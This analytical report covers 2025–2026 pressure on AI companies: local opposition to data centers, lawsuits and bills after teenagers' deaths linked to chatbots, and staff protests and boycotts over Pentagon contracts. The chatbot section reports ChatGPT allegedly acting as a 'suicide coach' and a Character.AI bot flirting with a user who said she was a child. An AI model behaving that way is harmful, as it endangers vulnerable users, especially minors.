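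A local refusal does not always stop a data center. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. Developers have also started to sue over refusals and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

The trackers earn money from interest in the subject. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients assess political risks to data centers, and it sells its full reports. Clients have more reason to buy advice if opposition looks dangerous. That doesn't make the counts false, and some of Data Center Watch's findings don't help its business. Its total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the number of opposition groups grew only from 833 to 843. It also reported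 that the projects affected in the second quarter made up more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period. If it finds projects partly because people are fighting them, that share will be higher than the share for all American projects.

### Electricity as a rival cause

Local opposition was one of several causes of data center delays in 2026. As many as half of the projects due to open worldwide that year could face delays, according to an analysis by the data firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes the delays to limited power, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, likewise calls trouble getting electricity "a big reason" for delays and also lists resistance. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked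 or delayed* (2025) warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

Local opposition and grid connection delays are hard to separate as causes because a power shortage produces both. When a region is short of power, developers wait longer for a connection and residents worry more about their bills. A developer that then withdraws may blame local opposition when it could not get electricity, or cite "market conditions" when the board was about to reject the project.

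How a project ended helps show whether public opposition was the cause. Of the 16 canceled projects that Relae counted in the third quarter, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). A developer with no hope of getting power would have had little reason to pursue its application as far as a formal denial. Public opposition is therefore a convincing explanation for most of the 11 projects that governments stopped, but a less certain one for the five withdrawals.

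These refusals are small beside the industry's plans. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need by 2035. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) forecasts 167 gigawatts by 2030, which would make the share smaller. The largest American technology companies still planned record capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, most of it on data centers.

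### Effects on the models themselves

Frontier developers need data centers to train models and to answer users' questions, so a shortage could slow AI down. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who wrote in May that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", particularly on building data centers. The analysts were advising investors on market risks and did not name any model that a company had postponed or made smaller because it lacked a site.

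Most of the refusals are also too recent to have had that effect. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios, so a project that a county rejected in the spring of 2026, before construction started, could hardly have opened before the spring of 2027. The models that companies released in 2026 ran on existing data centers. That year's cancellations could have affected those models only indirectly, for example by making a company more careful with the computing power it had.

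Most opponents did not ask for safer models. Some of the Ohio bans, like New York's pause, depend on how much electricity a building can use, while others cover every data center. Both kinds apply regardless of how thoroughly a company tests its models. A town that wins less noise, a limit on water use or a protected electricity rate has addressed what most of Gallup's respondents were worried about, and the developer can meet all three demands without changing how it trains or releases a model.

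A lasting shortage of data centers could change that, though not necessarily in the way people worried about AI would like. Developers might train fewer large models, which would give governments more time to write rules. But they might instead cut safety tests to save computing power, or build more data centers in countries where residents have less say.

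## Chatbots, children and teenagers

Parents whose children had died after long relationships with chatbots asked AI companies to change their models, which opponents of data centers had rarely done. Several companies altered their products within weeks. Much of the early criticism was directed at Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Character.AI was not a frontier developer, but OpenAI soon faced similar accusations about ChatGPT.

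### The deaths and what followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". Other families have made similar accusations, including two in Texas who sued Character.AI over psychological harm to children aged 11 and 17.

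| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, which announces new limits for minors the same day |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal guidelines let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, which promises improvements the same day |
| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how they protect children from harm by chatbots |
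| September 16, 2025 | Bereaved parents testify at a Senate hearing |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT |
| October 13, 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 243 on companion chatbots |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18 |
| May 13, 2026 | OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act |
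| June 29, 2026 | The House passes a children's online safety bill that covers chatbots |
| August 5, 2026 | A Senate committee approves the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on chatbots |

### What the companies changed

OpenAI developed its parental controls with Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws (The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025)). A parent can link an account to a teenager's and then reduce sensitive content, turn off voice or image generation, or set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the conversation. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI says it will contact the parents unless they have opted out.

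These controls work only on a linked account, so a teenager can avoid them by opening another one. OpenAI partly addresses this with age prediction. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, applies extra protections. If the estimate is inconclusive, the system treats the user as under 18, according to Android Authority. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. In August 2026 OpenAI put these protections into a separate version of the product, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

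Character.AI went further, first limiting users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and then, from November 25, 2025, barring them from open-ended conversations. They could still read old chats and make videos and stories with the characters. The company planned to identify minors from their conversations and connected social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages.

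There is little good evidence on whether any of this protects teenagers. The limits that Character.AI announced in October 2024 were supposed to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. A year later, a reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her. Nolan says that Character.AI later removed the chatbot. The conversation shows that telling a chatbot you were a child did not always trigger the limits, though the reporter was an adult and one conversation can't show how often they failed.

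In a better test, researchers posing as teenagers would hold hundreds of scripted conversations with the chatbots before and after each change, and publish the failure rate. This would measure only what the chatbots wrote. To learn whether fewer teenagers come to harm, researchers would also need data on users' wellbeing, including that of teenagers who had moved to a less restricted app. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million for research that includes developing tools to measure AI's risks to children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*).

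### What the intervals show

Character.AI announced its first limits on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company can't develop new safeguards in a day, so it must have been working on them already. It may have known that the lawsuit was coming, or it may have planned the changes for other reasons and brought the announcement forward. The timing is strong evidence that the lawsuit affected when the company announced the limits, but much weaker evidence that the company would not have introduced them without the lawsuit.

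OpenAI's response followed a similar pattern. According to Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls*, the company published a post about helping people in distress on the day the Raines sued and had set out its next steps by September 2. It released the parental controls 34 days after the lawsuit, which is enough time to finish a feature but a short time to build one from scratch, especially with an outside partner.

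OpenAI announced the parental controls in early September, before the FTC sent its orders and before the parents testified in the Senate, so neither event prompted the announcement. OpenAI could still have expected official scrutiny once the lawsuit became news. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, published that month, described such steps as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation.

Character.AI announced its new limits eight months after Setzer died, and OpenAI made its promises four months after Adam Raine died. Both companies acted when a family made a public legal claim. But OpenAI may not have known about Raine's death until his parents sued, so the delay doesn't prove that it ignored the death until there was publicity.

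Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and by then several other events could also have prompted it. Other families had sued, the FTC had opened its inquiry 48 days before the announcement, and journalists kept finding disturbing characters on the app. On October 28, the day before the announcement, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The company could not have planned its ban in one day, but it could have heard earlier that the bill was coming.

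### Damages, regulators, public anger and money

The threat of damages best explains the first responses, because the companies announced them on the days they were sued. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out the main legal theories in these cases. Families argue that the chatbots were defectively designed, that developers knew of the dangers but did not warn users, and that developers were negligent in releasing the chatbots without enough testing. If a company leaves its product unchanged after such a lawsuit, the next family can more easily argue that the company knew of the danger. The risk of damages grew in May 2025, when a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case.

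Regulators probably mattered more to Character.AI's ban. The company cited questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter on the app. Companies' explanations of their own conduct are weak evidence, but the timing fits this one. Before the ban, the FTC had asked Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies how they tested for harm to children and how they made money from keeping users engaged. FTC (2025) describes the inquiry as a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, unlike the commission's later subpoenas over safety incidents. Companies still had to answer, and the FTC could use what it learned to decide whom to investigate.

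Meta is a partial comparison, since neither the Garcia nor the Raine lawsuit named it. After Reuters published the chatbot guidelines, Meta removed the examples, which it called inaccurate, and said it would let parents stop their children from chatting with AI characters. Bad publicity and pressure from officials were apparently enough to produce that concession without a lawsuit over a teenager's death. But Meta had also received one of the FTC's orders and letters from senators, so the concession can't be attributed to public anger alone.

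Public anger also had an influence through the lawsuits and inquiries. Parents told their children's stories to reporters and senators, and elected officials had an obvious reason to be seen helping them. Three months before the Raine lawsuit, the Echelon poll had found almost universal concern about children seeing sexualised AI content. Because concern was already that high, it can't explain why OpenAI acted in September and not in June, though it would have made an unchanged product harder to defend.

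There is no comparable sign that advertisers demanded the changes. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* warned that the ban could make young people harder to reach with ads, which would have given advertisers a reason to oppose it. Investors may have worried about lawsuits, but no public record shows that they pushed for the ban.

Character.AI could also afford to ban teenagers from open-ended chat, because it would keep most of its customers. Fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users said they were minors, though the true share was probably higher, since some children lie about their age.

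OpenAI had a commercial reason to introduce age prediction. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to allow adult content, which it could hardly do without a way to keep minors out. Public concern about children may have made age prediction necessary, but OpenAI also stood to gain from it by selling a less restricted product to adults.

### SB 243 and the bills that followed

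The California Senate passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 4 in June 2025, before the Raines sued. Their case therefore can't be why legislators took up the subject, although its publicity may have helped the bill through its final votes. Garcia sued before the bill was introduced, and she campaigned for it.

SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide that includes referring users to a crisis service. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

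The version that the Senate passed also prohibited chatbots from manipulating users into staying engaged, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. Legislators dropped that prohibition before the final vote. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. He had made a similar choice on catastrophic risk, vetoing SB 1047 and later signing the milder SB 53.

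Other states followed quickly. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026 (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). New York's legislature voted unanimously in June to prohibit companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The bill still needed the governor's signature.

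Companies helped write some of the bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines similar bills that apply child protections only in narrow circumstances. Arizona's bill requires certain disclosures only for minors who hold an account, so a child using a free chatbot without logging in would not be covered. Public concern may have led these states to consider chatbot laws, while the companies influenced which chatbots and users the bills covered.

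### Bills that stalled in Congress

Congress gave bills on chatbots and minors much more attention than it gave most other AI bills, but none of the main federal proposals had become law by August 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors, with criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit self-harm or engage in sexual conduct with them | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0 |
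| CHATBOT Act | Require parental consent and family accounts, and alert parents if a child on such an account is suicidal | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep memories of their chats | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | Make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
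| KIDS Act | Require "reasonable policies" against some harms, and parental controls for chatbots | House, 267–117 |

Parents pressed senators directly. On the eve of the GUARD Act vote in April, the Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, sent senators a letter that hundreds of people had signed. It criticised proposals limited to the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) connects this criticism with the CHATBOT Act, which OpenAI favoured. In May, bereaved mothers and other supporters of KOSA chanted "Mark it up" at Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee had to consider the bill. The committee did so three months later, according to CT Mirror (2026).

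People who supported protecting children still disagreed about how to do it. KOSA would impose a "duty of care", which its supporters consider essential but some civil liberties groups see as a threat to free speech. The House bill has a weaker standard, and KOSA's main sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, opposed it for that reason (Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026)). An earlier version of KOSA passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but stalled in the House. Senators get credit with parents for voting for such a bill even if it doesn't become law.

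The dispute over state AI laws was another obstacle. Concern about child safety helped unite senators against the moratorium in 2025, but IAPP reported that in 2026 Blackburn was negotiating a package that would combine children's protections with federal preemption. This gave supporters of preemption a reason to back KOSA, but it also led opponents of preemption to have a reason to resist a package that included KOSA. Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in July but did not endorse her proposal.

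OpenAI endorsed KOSA the day after the parents' rally. OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* says the company wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes of social media, where protections came too late. Techdirt's *OpenAI's KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face* (2026) instead attributes the endorsement to political bargaining, a need for good publicity and a wish for rules that hold back competitors.

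OpenAI gave up little by endorsing KOSA, which supports part of Techdirt's criticism. OpenAI described KOSA as protecting young users of social media, so its heaviest burdens would fall on companies such as Meta. OpenAI said chatbots needed separate rules, and the chatbot bill it favoured was narrower than the one the bereaved parents wanted. The lawsuits and the rally made an endorsement more useful to OpenAI, but supporting KOSA did not require it to change ChatGPT.

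### The cost of checking ages

Any rule that treats children differently requires companies to know who is a child. If a law applies only when a company has "actual knowledge" of a user's age, the company can avoid its duties by not asking. Extending the law to users whom the company should have recognised as minors gives it a reason to collect more information about everyone. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in a post quoted by Roll Call that the House bill could push platforms towards using identity documents and facial scans, even though it does not explicitly require age checks.

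Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, and that its age-prediction system restricts 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 adults. If the company makes the system more cautious, it might catch 98 minors but also restrict 135 adults. More than half of the people it asks for a selfie or an identity document would then be adults. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. This reduces the risk of a leak, but users must still trust another company.

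Parental controls and bans also have drawbacks. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to the federal government imposing a single approach on families. Alerts to parents could save a teenager's life, but they could also discourage teenagers who fear a parent's reaction from asking for help. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, welcomed the company's ban but warned that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots could hurt them.

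The constitutional objections are a practical problem even for supporters of the rules. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology told senators that KOSA and the CHATBOT Act raised "significant constitutional concerns" (K-12 Dive). A narrower law could therefore protect more children than a strict one if courts would uphold only the narrower law.

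### Did child safety move faster than catastrophic risk?

Companies changed their products faster over child safety than over catastrophic risk, but the difference in lawmaking was smaller. Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, two weeks before SB 243, on companion chatbots. Illinois passed its frontier safety law, SB 315, without the proposed liability for harm to children. Child safety did lead to many more state bills and more votes in Congress. California legislators also passed SB 243 only about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, while SB 53 took more than a year and a half, counting from their work on its predecessor, SB 1047, in early 2024.

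One reason for the difference is that senators can meet identifiable victims, such as Megan Garcia, whereas a catastrophe that has not happened has none. Child safety advocates had both personal stories and expert information, which held legislators' attention equally well in Schiff and Schiff's email experiment.

The families could also sue, because they could point to a particular product, a record of conversations and a death, while a person worried about a future AI catastrophe has no injury to bring to court. The political coalition was also unusually broad. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, led the GUARD Act with Blumenthal, a Democrat. Cruz worked on the CHATBOT Act with the Democrat Brian Schatz, although Cruz had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

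How much giving way would hurt a company's business may matter as much as any of these. OpenAI could add parental controls and a separate version for teenagers while still selling the same underlying models to adults and businesses. But a strict rule on catastrophic risk could require it to delay a new model for every customer while its competitors released theirs.

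## Staff revolts and boycotts over military contracts

Limits on military use are harder for an AI company to concede than parental controls, because the military may refuse to buy on those terms. In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its employees objected. In early 2026, OpenAI added terms to a Pentagon agreement within three days of a public backlash. Two months later, Google signed an agreement with weaker limits despite its employees' protests.

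### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Management defended the contract at first, but in June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew it when it ran out the following year. Days later, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

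Pressure from staff explains Google's decision on Maven better than public concern does. Employees made a specific demand, managers resisted and then gave in, and there was no large consumer boycott at the time. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites Maven as an example of AI workers using the leverage that their scarce skills give them. Google also lost little money by giving in, because the contract brought in a tiny fraction of its revenue.

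Employee protests over the Maven contract changed what Google did, but they didn't stop the military from using AI on drone footage. Google let the contract run to its end, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Pi and colleagues, who compared 43 disputes over AI, therefore overstate the effect slightly when they describe Maven as a contract that employee protests halted.

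Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Two senior Google executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. The pledge was Google's own policy, so the company didn't need anyone's consent to drop it.

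### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop AI prototypes for the Pentagon. Anthropic's contract, signed that July, was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

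Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company refused because it believes AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

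The next day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said the company would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

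But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and several of its limits mostly restated existing rules. OpenAI's models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The surveillance clause protected Americans' "private information", but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that did not cover location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities can lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance.

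### How many people left ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon agreement. The campaign, which also took part in street marches, objected to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its supporters also complained that American immigration authorities used tools powered by ChatGPT-style models, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The campaign already claimed 700,000 participants when someone posted *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* on a discussion forum, and a later comment there put the figure at 1.2 million. After the agreement, the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, and then 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

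The 2.5 million includes anyone who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, and none of the other figures is a count of people who left either. Even if all 2.5 million had been users who quit, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

App data is better evidence of what people did. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower.

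| ChatGPT in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls on Saturday, February 28 | Up 295% on the day before |
| Average daily uninstalls, February 28 to March 3 | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| One-star reviews on February 28 | Up 775% on the day before |
| Website visits on Sunday, March 1 | Down 17% on the previous week |
| Daily app users on March 1 | Down 2% on the previous week |

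The most quoted figure is the 295% increase in uninstalls, but Lee does not say how many uninstalls there were. If, for example, 1,000 of every million users delete the app on a normal day, a 295% increase would raise that to 3,950, and 996,050 would still have it. The small fall in daily users suggests that something like this happened. The 17% drop in website visits may partly reflect lower weekend use, since Lee's comparison date, February 23, was a Monday.

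Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart on February 28. Its American downloads had already jumped 37% on February 27, before most people could have heard about OpenAI's agreement, so Anthropic's refusal probably attracted some new users who were not leaving ChatGPT in protest. Tech Newsday noted that the analytics company Similarweb also cautioned that factors unrelated to the dispute may have contributed. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

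### What OpenAI amended

On March 2 OpenAI published new wording that it had agreed on with the department. Neither side had formally signed it when Axios reported the change.

| Subject | Published terms, February 28 | Added on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Covered, if the tracking or monitoring is deliberate |
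| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | May not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or policy requires a human | No change |

A Pentagon analyst might buy phone location records and ask the model which Americans attended a protest. Under the first wording, the department could have argued that records anyone can buy are not private information. The new wording, read plainly, prohibits this use, so it probably narrows what the contract allows.

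If the analyst instead searched the same records for a foreign agent's contacts and the results included 5,000 Americans, the department could say that it had not tracked them deliberately. The new clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might read it as banning only surveillance that is already illegal. That reading is hard to reconcile with the clause's explicit mention of purchased data, which is generally legal to buy, but a court could still accept it.

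Outsiders also can't check how the new wording fits with the rest of the contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance, but that unpublished sections might undermine it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes heavily redacted contract documents that include a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this clause in a draft and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation.

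OpenAI has some practical control that doesn't depend on how a court reads the clause. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff working on the project. These arrangements let it detect some violations, but it would still have to be willing to confront the Pentagon over them.

### When boycotts work

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He found that roughly a quarter to a third of the companies made some concession. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received more press coverage, and those whose reputations had already declined were especially vulnerable.

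King's sample includes only boycotts that at least one major newspaper reported, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower. Press coverage may not have caused all of the difference, since reporters are more likely to cover a boycott over serious misconduct, which a company might have corrected anyway.

Damage to a company's reputation can matter more than lost sales because it also influences people who never join the boycott. Researchers may turn down job offers, business customers may choose a rival, and legislators may find it easier to vote for restrictions. Managers also have to respond before they know how long the bad publicity will last.

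A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that OpenAI spends less on computing when someone gives up the free version, although investors may lose confidence. When a subscriber paying $20 a month leaves, however, OpenAI loses $240 a year. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, so about 417,000 of these subscribers would have to leave for a full year to cost it as much revenue. QuitGPT's total doesn't show how many subscribers left.

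A company under pressure can also improve its image without giving the boycotters what they want. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King found in *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013) that boycotted companies tended to publicise more of their good works, especially when the boycott got a lot of press coverage. OpenAI's new contract language is stronger evidence of real change than such publicity, but weaker evidence than a published contract would be.

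OpenAI fits King's description of a vulnerable company. The press covered its Pentagon agreement heavily, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and criticism of Brockman's political spending.

### Which pressure moved OpenAI

The speed of OpenAI's reversal is good evidence that outside pressure mattered. On Saturday it told the public that its agreement was the most protective yet, and by Monday it had negotiated additions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' sources said Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. If OpenAI had already planned the new clause, it would have had good reason to include it before publishing the terms.

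Pressure from customers may partly explain how quickly OpenAI acted, but not what it changed. QuitGPT's earlier complaints were about political donations and immigration enforcement, and the amendment addressed neither. Daily use had barely fallen, although OpenAI could not have known that weekend whether the uninstalls would continue.

Criticism of the contract's wording explains the content of the new clause much better. Critics had warned that the agreement still allowed mass surveillance, and the new clause specifically mentioned purchased data. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

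Brown's statement also suggests that some employees shared the critics' concerns. Nolan reports dissent inside OpenAI and at least one senior resignation, and Altman addressed his explanation to staff before sharing it publicly. The employees' influence is hard to separate from that of the outside critics because both groups objected to the same contract at the same time.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms made OpenAI's terms a public issue. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so journalists could compare what the two companies had been willing to sign. If Anthropic had accepted, far fewer people would probably have read the clause about private information in OpenAI's contract.

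The Pentagon also had to agree to the new wording. It had reason to, because it had just failed to reach a deal with Anthropic and risked losing a second supplier. It could also present the change as no concession. An official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

### Google's employees try again

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. In the letter, quoted by IBTimes UK, they asked Google to "reject any classified workloads". About 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

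Some employees had tried to influence the negotiations earlier. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organised a petition asking the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight for limits. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner says that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed it, and that Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner hoped that Dean could stop the deal, or force Google to add ethical restrictions, by threatening to leave.

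Google's contract says that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, judged on the available evidence that the agreement is "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

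Google could have asked the Pentagon for the wording that OpenAI had published in March, but it accepted weaker terms. It faced much less public attention than OpenAI had, and King's findings would predict weaker terms in that case. However, the Pentagon was in a stronger position by then. It had already punished Anthropic for refusing, and it had other suppliers. By May 1 it had classified-network agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

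Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' influence. She said Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. The 2026 letter had about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition, from a larger workforce. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

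The labour market can't explain all of the change. In 2021, before the industry's largest layoffs, Google and Amazon employees campaigned against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel. Google was still hiring heavily, but it kept that contract too. Its managers had apparently already become less willing to let employees veto government work.

Staff kept resigning after the Pentagon deal, but their resignations did not change it. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had quit over the contracts. Dean also left later, though *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) says no public information ties Dean's departure to the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon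 Contract*). Because these people left one at a time over six months, Google could replace them.

### Reasons to accept and the price of refusing

OpenAI said that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting the technology. It also said it wanted to ease tension between the Pentagon and AI companies, and had asked for its rivals to be offered the same terms. Google's response to the October resignations was more general. Its spokesperson said that the company reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles and protects employees who raise concerns, according to a BBC report relayed in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026).

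The Pentagon argued that the law, not a private company, should determine how the military uses AI. This argument is strongest for military operations, where a supplier's restrictions could make a system fail when soldiers depend on it. It is weaker for surveillance with purchased data, because existing law leaves much of it unrestricted.

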